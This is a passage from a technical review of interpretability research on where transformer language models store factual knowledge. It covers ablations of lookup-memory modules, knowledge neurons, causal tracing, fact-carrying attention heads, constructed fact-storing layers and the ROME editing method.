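| The memory's router | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| The backbone's feed-forward layers | 20.6% | 0.1% |

Zeroing the backbone's attention layers also destroyed both abilities.

The router has only 98,304 weights, about 0.15% as many as the experts, and can hardly contain 40,000 facts. Yet the model recalled even less without it than without the experts. With the router's weights at zero, the choice of experts no longer depends on the question, so the facts may all still be stored where the model can't reach them. Removing the backbone's feed-forward layers reduced recall nearly as much on average, although recall ranged from 0.9% to 62.4% across the five copies. Switching off any one of these parts alone would have seemed to confirm that it was the main store of facts.

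It is hard to explain why silencing the memory's output left 33% of the facts while zeroing the experts' weights left only 2%. Niu points out that the two interventions act at different places and warns against equating their results. But an expert whose weights are all zero should contribute nothing, so zeroing the weights should have almost the same effect as silencing the whole memory. The 33% is therefore an uncertain measure of how much factual knowledge the backbone holds.

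In the partial deletions, the model lost the ability to combine facts before it lost the facts themselves. Deleting a quarter of the experts' weights left recall almost perfect but lowered the two-step score by about a third. With half of the weights deleted, the model could still state 79% of the facts but could combine hardly any. In the Engram experiment and in Jin and colleagues' pruning tests, by contrast, factual recall was among the first abilities to decline.

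A two-step question needs two facts, so some extra loss is expected. But if each fact had a 79% chance of surviving, about 63% of the pairs would survive, and the model kept only 2.5% of its normal two-step score. This is probably partly because the model can name an entity just by scoring it above every other answer, but to look up a second fact about that entity, it needs a running vector close enough to normal for the memory to respond correctly. The two-step questions were also new combinations, whereas the single facts had all appeared in training, and that alone may make the two-step answers more fragile.

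Damage to a store of facts can ruin a task that uses the facts before it ruins a test of recalling them, so Engram's performance losses in mathematics and programming don't prove that the table held mathematical procedures.

The number of weights deleted was a poor guide to how much recall fell. In conventional 12-layer models without a memory, deleting a random 14.4 million weights from the transformer blocks cut recall to 19% on average, while deleting 16 million weights from the memory's experts left recall at 98%. Niu treats this as a rough check rather than a fair comparison, because a conventional model uses all its weights for every token and the memory uses only two of its 128 experts. Any comparison of a memory with "an equally large part of the backbone" will have the same problem.

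### The right place and the wrong place

Silencing the whole memory can't show whether a given fact sits in a particular part of it. For about 100 facts in each copy of the model, Niu identified the expert that received the most routing weight (93–98%), then suppressed either that expert or something else.

| What Niu suppressed | Facts recalled |
|---|---|
| The fact's main expert, at every read | 16.9% |
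| The fact's main expert, at the first read only | 80.8% |
| A different expert | 100% |
| A random site outside the memory | 98.8% |

Recall of a fact depended on one particular expert, at least for these facts, which Niu chose because the model predicted them with very high confidence. The model reads from its memory three times, and when it failed to retrieve a fact at the first read, it could usually retrieve it at a later one. An ablation therefore has to cover every point at which a model can use the part being tested.

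The wrong-expert control is easy to pass. The router uses only two experts at a time, so a different expert will usually have been inactive, and suppressing an inactive expert changes nothing. A harder test would have suppressed an expert that was supplying something else needed to answer the question. Still, the result rules out the idea that any damage to the memory makes the model lose facts.

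Niu's design removes several of the doubts about Engram. We know the model learned the facts because it could recite them before the knockout. Guessing would rarely work, since a random answer is right about once in 2,000 tries and an invented entity's name gives no hint of its properties. Each entity is also a single token, so wrong answers can't come from a lost ability to assemble names from fragments.

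But this world contains no passages, so the experiment doesn't test whether reading comprehension survives. Its questions all have the same form, and no entity is famous the way Napoleon is. Niu doesn't claim that the findings carry over to models trained on ordinary language. In a separate check on ordinary web text, the small backbone had a perplexity of 26.5 without a memory and 21.7 with one. A conventional model with no memory, but about as many weights as the backbone and memory combined, reached 21.2. Here too, other weights could replace the memory, although perplexity doesn't measure factual knowledge specifically.

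### A memory that closed itself

A model can also leave its memory unused. This happened in the two Metis-1.6 models described in *Think Twice*, whose gates nearly closed during training. The larger model, Logos, had 1.77 billion weights in its memory and 10.2 billion elsewhere. Deleting all the memory weights improved its average loss on held-out text very slightly, from 1.1844 to 1.1838 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). The smaller model, Praxis, improved by 0.0016 nats.

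Average loss is a poor measure of whether a model has lost rare facts, as the pruning experiments showed, so these figures don't rule out a few lost answers. Removing the memory changed Logos's top prediction for the next token in about 2% of cases. But the memory never altered the running vector by more than 0.85% of its length, so it can't have had much effect.

The report's author, Giulianno Vollmer, suggests two reasons. One is redundancy. Most layers in these models are Mamba-2 layers, an alternative to attention, and each includes a convolution that combines four neighbouring tokens. Two such layers run before the first lookup, so the model may already have done the work a phrase table could save it. The other is crowding, since each table had only about 1.7 million rows for all the phrases in 805 billion tokens of text.

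Crowding can't be the whole explanation, because Engram-27B's tables were probably not much less crowded. If each of its two modules has its own sixteen tables, 5.7 billion weights come to about 2.2 million rows per table, though its training text was only a third as long. The design of the gate may matter more. Engram's gate takes the retrieved memory into account, but the gate in Metis-1.6 uses only the running vector and a learned constant, so it can't distinguish a good row from a bad one. If the bad rows did enough harm, the easiest remedy was to shut out every row, good or bad.

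Vollmer did not test either explanation by training a model with a larger table or without the convolutions. The evidence is one researcher's account of two models, and a programming error affected both. The optimizer Vollmer chose never ran, and the attention layers used a different method from the one intended. Vollmer therefore describes every conclusion about the design as conditional on that mistake, and plans to try again with a table of 50 billion weights for rare facts.

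Despite these reservations, Metis-1.6 shows that a model with a lookup table doesn't necessarily store facts in it. Of two models with similar tables, one may depend on its table for most of its trivia while the other works just as well without it. An ablation can show which is true of a particular model, but not what phrase tables do in general.

### Adding a memory afterwards

A backbone that finished training before a memory was added can't have offloaded facts to that memory during training. In *Memory Is Not Always Needed*, Bi, Chen and colleagues (2026) attached Engram-style memories of about 330 million weights to two finished models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, and trained the memories on tens of thousands of worked examples in biology or chemistry. Turning such a memory off should give back the original model, so the difference between on and off is much closer to what the memory adds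 than it would be if the two had been trained together.

That difference was small, and the memory sometimes raised accuracy and sometimes lowered it. On questions about laboratory protocols, the memory raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 46% to 53%, while Qwen3-8B stayed at 60%. On putting the steps of a protocol in order, accuracy rose from 39% to 43% in Qwen3-8B and stayed at 22% in Qwen2.5-7B. On a test of understanding molecules, the memory lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 63% to 56%.

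Bi and colleagues also sorted the questions by how the original model had answered them. On questions it had answered inconsistently across attempts, the memory raised accuracy by about 2 points in biology and lowered it by about 4 in chemistry. On chemistry questions where the original model had made a reasoning error, the memory brought a gain of 4.7 points. They conclude that a lookup can repair a missing association in one case and disrupt sound reasoning in another. The best position for the memory also depended on the task. Layers 27 and 28 worked best for finding errors in protocols, and layers 15 and 16 worked best for answering questions about them. The model did best at putting steps in order with no memory.

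They therefore built a router that uses features of the question to decide whether to switch the memory on. It did better than a random router that switched the memory on equally often, so the gains came from choosing the right questions. However, a simpler arrangement did better on some measures, and many of the differences between arrangements are about as large as the variation between repeated runs.

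These tests measure scientific reasoning, and a memory trained on a few tens of thousands of examples is unlikely to have stored many facts, so the results don't show how much TriviaQA knowledge a table can add. But they suggest that the huge losses in Engram-27B occur because the model was trained with its memory, since a similar module made a modest difference to models that had been trained without one.

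### Training a model not to store facts

If recall and reading are separable, it should be possible to train a model that reads well but knows few facts. Two groups have tried this by changing what the model learns from, without switching off any part of it afterwards.

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, moved facts into a database. A second language model went through about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia text and inserted a database query wherever a fact came up. In a sentence about Napoleon's birth, for instance, the text now contains a query for Napoleon's birth date, then the database's reply, and then the date as it stood in the original sentence. Training skips the reply when it calculates the loss:

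L = −Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₍earlier₎)

where xₜ is the token at position t, and mₜ is 0 for tokens that came from the database and 1 for all others. The model is never penalised for failing to predict the reply. By the time it reaches the date in the sentence itself, it can copy it from a few tokens earlier. In effect, the method turns a recall task into a very short reading task.

The resulting database holds 54.6 million facts. With access to it, a model with 382 million weights matched the factual precision of Meta's Llama 2 7B, which is about eighteen times as large. On five tests of language understanding, the models did about as well as ordinary models of the same size trained on the same text. They predicted new Wikipedia text better, with a perplexity of 6.3 instead of 7.7 for the largest model, although the database supplied some of the answers.

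The separation is incomplete, and Zhao and colleagues describe the model's internal knowledge as limited rather than absent. They extracted only facts that fit a simple pattern of an entity, a relation and a value. The model can still learn anything else from the text, including facts the annotating model missed. Still, this design discourages the backbone from learning the facts in the database. Nothing in Engram's training prevents the backbone from keeping its own copy, which may be why DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash could answer so many trivia questions with its table empty.

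A more drastic approach is to remove names from the training text. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) replaced the names of people, places, organisations and other things with labels such as PERSON184. A label stays the same throughout one document but means nothing in the next, so the model can follow a story about a person without learning anything lasting about them. For each of these models, they also trained a standard model of the same design on the original text. The table shows results for the pair with 1.7 billion weights, trained on 20 billion tokens. LAMA tests single facts, and Natural Questions consists of real search queries.

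| Test | Standard model | Model trained without names |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA, no context | 33.8% | 3.7% |
| LAMA, with context | 38.9% | 45.6% |
| SQuAD, no passage | 27.5% | 1.9% |
| SQuAD, with passage | 49.8% | 56.7% |
| Natural Questions, with context | 25.9% | 30.6% |

The passage raised the standard model's SQuAD score by 22 points and raised the score of the model trained without names by 55. The same pattern appeared in all seven pairs of models, which ranged from 135 million to 3 billion weights. Other ways of corrupting the training text, such as masking random tokens or shuffling the names, improved reading only marginally, so the improvement isn't a general benefit of harder training.

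The collapse in recall is weaker evidence than it looks that the model lacks these facts, because Cohen and colleagues also replaced the names in the test questions. A question about where the Battle of El Alamein took place would refer to the battle only as an event with a label, and nobody could answer that without a passage, however much history they knew. The stronger reason to think the model lacks these facts is that its training text hardly ever connected them with names, apart from the 10–13% of names that the software missed.

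The replacement may also make reading easier. Each label is a single token that shows the type of thing it replaces, so a model answering a "where" question can look for a place label and copy it. The standard model has to find and reproduce a real name, which may be several tokens long. All the models also received extra training on each test, because they were too small to do well otherwise. Cohen and colleagues report that the trends held when they varied the anonymisation at test time, but the label format probably explains part of the reading advantage.

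Even if the advantage disappeared, the result would still show that a network can learn to read without storing facts about named people and places. This makes it plausible that reading survives when a model loses such facts, as it largely did in the Engram experiment. But these models only show that reading can develop without recall, not that a model trained in the usual way keeps the two abilities in different parts. They also still had a great deal of other knowledge that reading depends on, including the meanings of words and how everyday objects behave.

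Neither group built the reverse, a model that recalls facts but can't understand text. Such a model may be impossible to build, because a model has to understand even a closed-book question before it can answer.

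## Where do facts sit in a transformer with no memory module?

An ordinary transformer has no lookup table, yet it can answer almost as many trivia questions as a model that has one. MoE-27B, which Cheng and colleagues trained without a memory module, came within two points of Engram-27B on TriviaQA. Researchers began looking for facts in ordinary transformers years before Engram, and most looked in the feed-forward layers, which make up about two thirds of the weights in a conventional transformer.

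### Feed-forward layers as memories

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out that a feed-forward layer has almost the same form as a memory that pairs keys with values. Apart from some constant terms, its output is

FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

Here x is the running vector at one position, K and V are learned matrices with the same number of rows, and f is a function that typically replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row of K is a key, and the matching row of V is its value. Written out row by row, the formula becomes

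FF(x) = Σ mᵢvᵢ, where mᵢ = f(x · kᵢ)

If x points in a similar direction to the key kᵢ, the coefficient mᵢ is large, and the layer adds a lot of the value vᵢ to the residual stream. A feed-forward layer compares x with every key, whereas an Engram module reads only sixteen rows. In the 16-layer model that Geva and colleagues studied, a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 keys in each layer.

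To see what the keys respond to, the researchers picked 160 at random and collected the 25 pieces of training text that activated each one most strongly. Graduate students looked for patterns in these texts and found at least one for every key. A key in layer 1 responded to text ending in the word "substitutes", one in layer 6 to military text ending in "base" or "bases", and one in layer 16 to text about television shows. Keys in the lower nine layers mostly responded to wording, while those in the upper seven responded more to meaning.

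The values were harder to interpret. The researchers turned each value into a prediction of the next token and compared it with the token that followed the key's best-matching text. The two agreed in at most about 3.5% of cases, and almost never in the lower ten layers, though chance agreement would have been only 0.0004%. So the layers evidently store regularities of text, but a key that responds to text about television shows does not state a fact about any particular show. If the layers also store facts, these may lie in combinations of values. In at least 68% of the examples, a layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual value in it.

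### Knowledge neurons

Researchers also call each coefficient mᵢ a neuron. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the neurons behind individual facts. They used BERT, an older model that fills in blanks instead of continuing a text, and gave it prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is" followed by a blank. For each neuron, they calculated how the probability of the correct answer, P, changes as the neuron's value rises from zero to its normal level, w:

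score = w ∫₀¹ P′(αw) dα

They kept the neurons that scored highly across several wordings of the same fact, which left about four per fact out of nearly 37,000. Setting these to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. When they zeroed a similar number of neurons chosen only for being highly active, the probability fell by 1.5%.

The ablation is partly circular as evidence that the method found the right place. The integral works out to P(w) − P(0), the probability lost when that neuron alone is set to zero, so choosing neurons with high scores means choosing those whose removal does damage. The 29% shows how much a handful of neurons can matter, but not whether they hold the fact or only help produce the word "Dublin".

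Two other results are more independent. The neurons were active on web texts that mentioned both halves of a fact, with the answer blanked out, and nearly inactive on texts that mentioned only the first half. Facts of different types shared almost no neurons, but two facts of the same type, such as two capitals, shared an average of 1.2 of their four neurons, so some of these neurons may represent the relation rather than any one country.

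Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, applied the same method to grammar. They used sentences such as "Carl cures those horses", where "that horses" would be wrong, and found one neuron for singular words like "this" and another for plural words like "these". By the measures that Dai and colleagues had used, grammar was about as localised as facts and sat in the same upper layers. Zeroing the plural neuron also made "scattered" less likely, a word that has no grammatical number but appears more often with plurals.

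Zeroing the neurons flipped at most 5.2% of the model's grammatical choices. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite earlier tests in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended answer in 2% to 48% of cases. They conclude that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns" and not knowledge.

The grammar result shows that the method finds whatever pushes the model towards a particular word. Feed-forward layers could still hold facts, since one layer could hold both kinds of pattern. The size of the drop in probability also helps explain the failure to change answers. If "Dublin" starts at 80% and loses 29% of that, it still has 57% and remains the model's answer. Most of the support for the answer must then come from other parts of the model, some of which may compensate for the loss, as the backup heads in GPT-2 did.

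Larger models gave a stronger result in *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024). Each test question required two facts. For example, to answer "Who is the chairperson of the manufacturer of the Holden Caprice?", the model has to connect the car to General Motors, and General Motors to Mary Barra. The researchers used single-fact questions to find the neurons for each fact, then zeroed those neurons while the model answered the two-fact question.

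| Neurons set to zero | Mistral-7B | LLaMA2-7B | LLaMA3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 47.5% | 69.0% |
| Those for the first fact | 44.0% | 29.5% | 44.5% |
| Those for the second fact | 35.1% | 23.1% | 29.9% |
| Those for both facts | 14.6% | 17.2% | 6.4% |
| As many random neurons | 58.3% | 35.4% | 66.5% |

The result in the second row is less circular. The method selected these neurons for their effect on the answer "General Motors", but zeroing them also made the model worse at naming Mary Barra. The neurons seem to supply something the model uses for further reasoning, as well as making one answer more likely.

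### Tracing one fact through the network

Ablation asks what a model needs in order to answer. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, asked the opposite question of what is enough to bring a lost answer back. Their method, causal tracing, runs the same prompt three times. With the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", the steps are:

1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the experimenter saves every internal vector.
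2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer. The model can no longer tell what the sentence is about and will probably get the city wrong.
3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the experimenter replaces one internal vector with its saved clean version and lets the later layers continue from there.

The indirect effect of that vector is the probability of "Seattle" in the third run minus its probability in the second. Repeating the third run for every layer and token shows where the clean vectors help most. In a trace of a similar prompt in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), the noise reduced the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001.

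Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 factual statements through GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring a single vector at the last token of the subject ("Needle" in the example) recovered up to 8.7 points. At that token, restoring the output of feed-forward layers recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with up to 1.6 for attention layers. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer.

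From this they proposed that when the model reaches the end of a subject's name, middle feed-forward layers retrieve what it has stored about that subject, and attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. They then tried to change facts by altering a feed-forward layer, although whether tracing identifies the best place to do that is a separate question.

Like the Engram ablation, tracing can't distinguish storing a fact from recognising a name. Any vector that identifies the Space Needle can restore the answer "Seattle", even if a later layer supplies the city. The averages show an early feed-forward site and a late attention site, but Niu and colleagues found no clear division between the two for many individual facts.

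### How attention picks out the answer

A model that reads from left to right must process "Beats Music" identically in "Beats Music is owned by" and "Beats Music was founded in", because the words that differ come later. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) investigated how a model gets from the name to "Apple" in the first prompt. They studied about 1,200 prompts that GPT-2 XL answered correctly and a similar number for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights.

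They first prevented the last position in the prompt from attending to the subject's name, in a few neighbouring layers at a time. In the middle and upper layers, this lowered the probability of the correct answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, such as "is owned by", lowered it by 35–45%, and the layers where this mattered most were earlier. Information about what is being asked apparently reaches the last position before information about the subject does.

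The next experiment converted the vector at the end of the subject's name into token scores. In GPT-2, the top tokens for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". In later layers, close to half of the top 50 tokens for a typical subject also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about it. Zeroing the outputs of ten early feed-forward layers at that position reduced this share by about 88%, while zeroing attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%. The early feed-forward layers therefore assemble most of the description. However, a shared word such as "armor" is less specific than a fact, and some of the description could come from words that often occur together.

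The last step is to select the right item. In 68% of the prompts, at least one attention layer added to the last position a vector whose top token was the final answer. Feed-forward layers did this in 31%. The answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector, so the attention layers weren't just copying the most prominent item in the description.

Recall in these models therefore depends on both the early feed-forward layers and the later attention layers. Switching off the early feed-forward layers would leave little for attention to extract, and switching off later attention would leave the description unused. Either experiment alone could seem to show that the facts are stored in the layers that were switched off, as in the small model with invented facts.

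### Newer models don't all agree

The early studies mostly used BERT and the GPT-2 family. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) extended causal tracing to 17 models, using 100 facts that each model could complete correctly. Its DeepSeek models are versions of Qwen and LLaMA trained to imitate DeepSeek's R1, so they provide little evidence about how DeepSeek's own designs store facts.

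In a second test, the researchers restored a clean vector as before but held the output of either the attention or the feed-forward layers at its corrupted value. If restoring the vector no longer helps, its effect must have passed through those layers. The table compares the two tests for four models.

| Model | Early layers with the strongest tracing effect | Effect lost when attention is held back | Effect lost when feed-forward is held back |
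|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Feed-forward | 31% | 70% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | Feed-forward | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Attention | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Attention | 0% | 84% |

The Qwen models differ from the other two in the first test, but feed-forward layers dominate in all four models in the second. Choe and colleagues suspect that the second test underestimates attention, because information that can't pass through one attention layer may travel by another route. They therefore ran a third test, in which they zeroed the outputs of five consecutive layers at the end of the subject's name and counted how many relevant words remained among the model's top predictions. In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, zeroing early feed-forward layers caused the big losses. In the two Qwen-based models, zeroing early attention layers also caused a big loss. Choe and colleagues conclude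 that Qwen models store a substantial share of their facts in early attention.

The tests show that the Qwen models depend on early attention, but early attention may be doing something other than storing facts. For instance, attention joins the fragments of a name together, which could explain the dependence. Choe and colleagues repeated the tracing with single-token names, and the difference between the model families remained. This makes that explanation less likely, although early attention could still be bringing in other words from the prompt.

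The families are also less uniform than the table suggests. LLaMA-3.2-3B behaved like a Qwen model in the third test, and the 7-billion-weight distilled Qwen model gave inconsistent results. Choe and colleagues compared the models' feed-forward size, number of attention heads, type of attention and vocabulary, and none of these explained where recall was concentrated. Their results are a good reason not to generalise from GPT-2 to every transformer, but they don't yet give a reliable rule for predicting where a given model keeps facts.

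### Removing one layer at a time

Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, studied four versions each of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They removed one layer at a time by setting all its attention and feed-forward weights to zero, then tested each resulting model on school mathematics, competition mathematics, and TriviaQA without supporting documents.

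Removing layer 23 from the Qwen models, or certain layers from the Llama models (mainly 15 and 18), reduced accuracy in mathematics by 60–80%. The damaged models still wrote fluently. When asked how long it takes to read 120 pages at 0.4 pages per minute, the Qwen model without layer 23 set up the correct division but gave the result as 2,400 minutes instead of 300. On TriviaQA, by contrast, the largest drops were only 10–30%, and no layer stood out. This range must exclude the earliest layers, since the models couldn't produce coherent text without them.

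If a model kept its facts in a single store, the pattern would be the opposite, because removing one layer would ruin recall while removing many others would hardly matter. Nepal and colleagues conclude only that recall has no critical layers, which could happen in at least two ways. Suppose a model has 30 layers and a fact survives as long as one copy of it remains.

| Where the facts are | Facts lost when one layer goes | Facts lost when ten random layers go |
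|---|---|---|
| All in one layer | All or none | All or none |
| Each in one layer, spread evenly | 3% | 33% |
| Each in three random layers | None | 3% |

No layer is critical in the second or third arrangement, either because each layer holds only a small share of the facts (the second) or because every fact has backups (the third). Removing one layer at a time can hardly distinguish the two, particularly as the real losses of up to 30% must include some general damage. Removing ten layers would distinguish them in theory but would wreck a real model for other reasons. Comparing which questions the model gets wrong after each removal would be more practical. If each fact sat in one layer, removing layer 10 and removing layer 20 should make the model forget different facts.

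A model can also store partial copies of a fact in many layers, with no full copy in any of them. Suppose each of 20 layers adds 0.5 to the score for "Egypt" and 0.4 to the score for "Libya", giving totals of 10 and 8. Removing any one layer lowers the totals to 9.5 and 7.6, so the model still answers "Egypt".

With its memory off, Engram-27B kept 62% of its score on school mathematics and 29% on TriviaQA, whereas these models kept at least 70% on TriviaQA after losing a layer whose removal ruined their mathematics. This weakens one objection to the Engram result. Pruning experiments suggested that recall might be the first ability to fail after any damage, but removing these layers harmed mathematics much more than recall, so the pattern of losses depends on which part of the model is removed.

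The comparison is unequal because Engram's memory holds 21% of its model's weights, while one layer is only about a thirtieth of the layers in these models. Answer length may also explain some of the damage to mathematics, but it can't explain why layer 23 matters so much more than neighbouring layers. The study also didn't test reading comprehension, so it can't show whether the damage that leaves recall intact would also leave reading intact.

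In its experiments, removing only the feed-forward part of the critical early layer made both Qwen and Llama fail completely at mathematics, while removing only the attention part did less harm. So even if Qwen's early attention matters more for facts, its early feed-forward layers remain essential to the model as a whole.

### Heads for memory and heads for the prompt

Attention heads that copy from the prompt are the obvious candidates for the other half of a double dissociation. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, looked for these heads using prompts that contradict what the model learned in training. For example, a prompt states that the capital of Poland is London and then asks for the capital of Poland. The model answers "Warsaw" if it relies on its training and "London" if it relies on the prompt. They combined 248 countries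 and capitals into nearly 63,000 such prompts.

The more often a country appeared in the training text, the more likely the model was to give its real capital, and this effect was large. Larger models also gave the real capital more often, up to the largest tested, which had 2.8 billion weights.

The researchers then examined the 384 attention heads of Pythia-1.4b, an open model whose training data is public. They calculated how much each head's output raised the score of "Warsaw" relative to "London", and picked out one "memory head" in layer 15 and one "in-context head" in layer 19. They then multiplied a head's contribution by a number α to make it stronger or weaker. When they set α to −0.7 for the memory head, the model gave the answer from the prompt in 88% of cases and the memorised answer in 4%. Adjusting the in-context head had weaker effects, and it was generally harder to push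 the model towards the memorised answer.

One head can thus strongly influence which source determines the answer, but the experiment doesn't provide the other half of a double dissociation. An α of −0.7 reverses a head's effect, so that it lowers the score of the real capital, whereas switching the head off would mean setting α to zero. The two answers also compete in the same prompt. If "Warsaw" scores 10 and "London" 9, taking 2 points away from "Warsaw" makes the model answer "London", even though its ability to use the prompt hasn't changed.

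A proper test would score the model separately on two tasks, first with the memory head set to zero and then with the in-context head set to zero. In one task, the model would answer questions about real capitals with no hint in the prompt. In the other, it would answer questions about the capitals of made-up countries that the prompt describes. Even if zeroing each head damaged only that head's own task, the memory head might only fetch the answer, not store it. Yu and colleagues analysed the memory head's weights and found that it promotes geographical information, which is consistent with either role.

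### Can attention hold facts itself?

Attention clearly helps to retrieve facts, but it could also store them. The simplest mathematical model of a store is a matrix that adds up one term for each fact:

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + v₃k₃ᵀ + …

Let k₁ and v₁ be the vectors for Poland and Warsaw, k₂ and v₂ the vectors for Ireland and Dublin, and so on, and let W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + ⋯. If the k vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, then Wk₁ = v₁, because every other term contains a dot product that is zero. The matrix therefore maps each country's vector to its capital's vector. When there are more facts than dimensions, the k vectors can't all be at right angles, so other facts interfere with each lookup. The answer is still correct as long as the right capital scores highest.

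This formula is not specific to feed-forward layers. An attention head also multiplies the vector at one position by a learned matrix before adding the result to another position, so it could take in "Poland" and output "Warsaw". *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (Huang, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier theory of this kind, including work by Nichani and others, in which the number of facts a transformer can store grows in proportion to its size. It also cites evidence that real models may keep facts in both their attention and feed-forward layers.

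Some trained heads behave like the matrix W. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes a head in layer 9 that passes the name of a country to the end of the prompt. When the researchers fed the vector for a country's name directly into this head's matrix, without the processing that earlier layers normally add, it still produced some of the right capitals. A head in layer 10 that took part in the same task could not do this, and seemed to amplify whichever answer already ranked highest.

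Geva, Bastings and colleagues searched for such links more widely. When an attention layer delivered the correct answer, they checked whether any of its heads had a matrix that connected the subject directly to that answer. They found such a head in 30% of cases in GPT-2 XL and 39% in GPT-J. In GPT-2 XL the links were spread over 150 heads, some of which held hundreds. The search counted links from any token in the subject's name, so a few may come from names that give the answer away. But it used plain token vectors instead of the richer ones that heads normally receive, so it could also have missed links.

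So a trained transformer keeps facts in its attention layers as well as its feed-forward layers. This affects how to interpret an ablation of either kind. If half the link from Poland to Warsaw sits in a feed-forward layer and half in an attention head, removing either one might lose the answer, or the model might still answer correctly with either one removed.

### Swapping one set of facts for another

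Building the store by hand can avoid these ambiguities, because its contents are then known. In *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) calculated weights for feed-forward layers that hold a chosen list of facts. They count a fact as stored if the layer's output for a key, such as France, has a larger dot product with the right value, Paris, than with any other value on the list.

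Such a layer has a minimum size. Picking one of 1,024 possible answers takes 10 bits, so 10,000 arbitrary facts need at least 100,000 bits, however the layer encodes them. In general, the number of weights must grow at least in proportion to F log A, where F is the number of facts and A the number of possible answers. Dugan and colleagues cite experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li, among others, in which trained language models stored facts at this best possible rate. Those measurements cover whole models, however, and don't show how much each kind of layer contributes. The new construction also achieves that rate under some conditions, and it needs between 5 and 150 times fewer weights than an earlier one by Nichani and colleagues.

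Dugan and colleagues then put a layer of this sort into a single-block transformer, froze it, and trained the rest of the model. Each input was a string of junk symbols containing one meaningful key, and the model had to output that key's value. The attention weights might have stored the same facts during training, so a high score would not prove that the model used the layer. To check, they replaced the layer after training with one that held different facts, and the model got over 99% of the new facts right without further training.

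This is evidence of storage that switching a layer off can't provide, because the new contents produced answers the researchers had chosen in advance. In a second experiment, the model learned made-up sentences about books and their authors. After a swap, it again gave the new facts with over 99% accuracy, while its loss on all other tokens rose by no more than about 3%. The swap therefore changed the facts with little effect on the rest of the model's language, which is the separation Cheng and colleagues hoped to find in Engram.

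The researchers had to change the transformer to make this possible, though. In the junk-symbol task they removed the connections that normally carry the running vector past each layer, so everything had to pass through the feed-forward layer. They also fixed two of the attention matrices so that attention could move vectors but not transform them, which prevented it from storing links like the one from Poland to Warsaw. The experiment shows that a transformer can use a feed-forward layer as a replaceable store of facts, but not that it builds one when all its parts are free to learn.

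They also found that some layers stored more facts than others of the same size, but the surrounding transformer could retrieve a smaller share of those facts. The output of these layers tended to change sharply with small changes in the input, which may make it harder for the rest of the model to learn to use those layers.

Huang and colleagues studied a similar division of labour with a task that needs both the prompt and stored knowledge. Given "Albert Einstein → Germany, Isaac Newton → England, Marie Curie → ?", a model has to infer from the examples that the relation is nationality and then recall that Curie was Polish. They stored the facts in a fixed feed-forward layer and trained only part of the attention layer, which learned to compare the examples and identify the relation they share. The attention layer often needed just eight training examples, and a similar attention pattern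 emerged when the feed-forward layer had learned its facts through ordinary training. In this model, damage to attention would make the answers wrong even though the feed-forward layer still held every fact.

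## Does locating facts tell us where to edit or delete them?

Many studies have used editing and deletion as independent tests of where a model keeps a fact. If the fact is kept in certain weights, changing them should change the fact, and erasing them should make the model forget it. These tests support a claimed location only if the same change would work less well in other parts of the network.

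### Tracing a fact and then editing it

Meng and colleagues, who introduced causal tracing, built an editing method on their results. The method, ROME, alters the output matrix W of one feed-forward layer. Let k be the vector that W receives at the last token of the subject's name, and v* an output that would lead the model to the new answer. ROME replaces W with

W + (v* − Wk)uᵀ, where uᵀk = 1

Multiplying the new matrix by k gives v*. ROME picks the direction of u so that the change disturbs other inputs as little as possible. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, ROME normally edits layer 6 because tracing effects averaged over many facts are strongest in the early to middle layers.

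For many individual facts, however, tracing points to the first three layers or to layers 16–20. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Peter Hase and three colleagues tested whether a fact is easier to edit at the layers where tracing finds it. They took 652 facts that GPT-J could complete correctly from CounterFact, a collection of short prompts that each come with a false replacement answer. In one, the Autonomous University of Madrid moves from Spain to Sweden. For each fact and layer they calculated two numbers:

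tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noised) / (p_clean − p_noised)

edit score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

Causal tracing measures how much of the probability of "Spain" returns when clean outputs replace the noisy ones in five neighbouring feed-forward layers. The editing test compares the probability of "Sweden" before and after ROME edits one of those layers.

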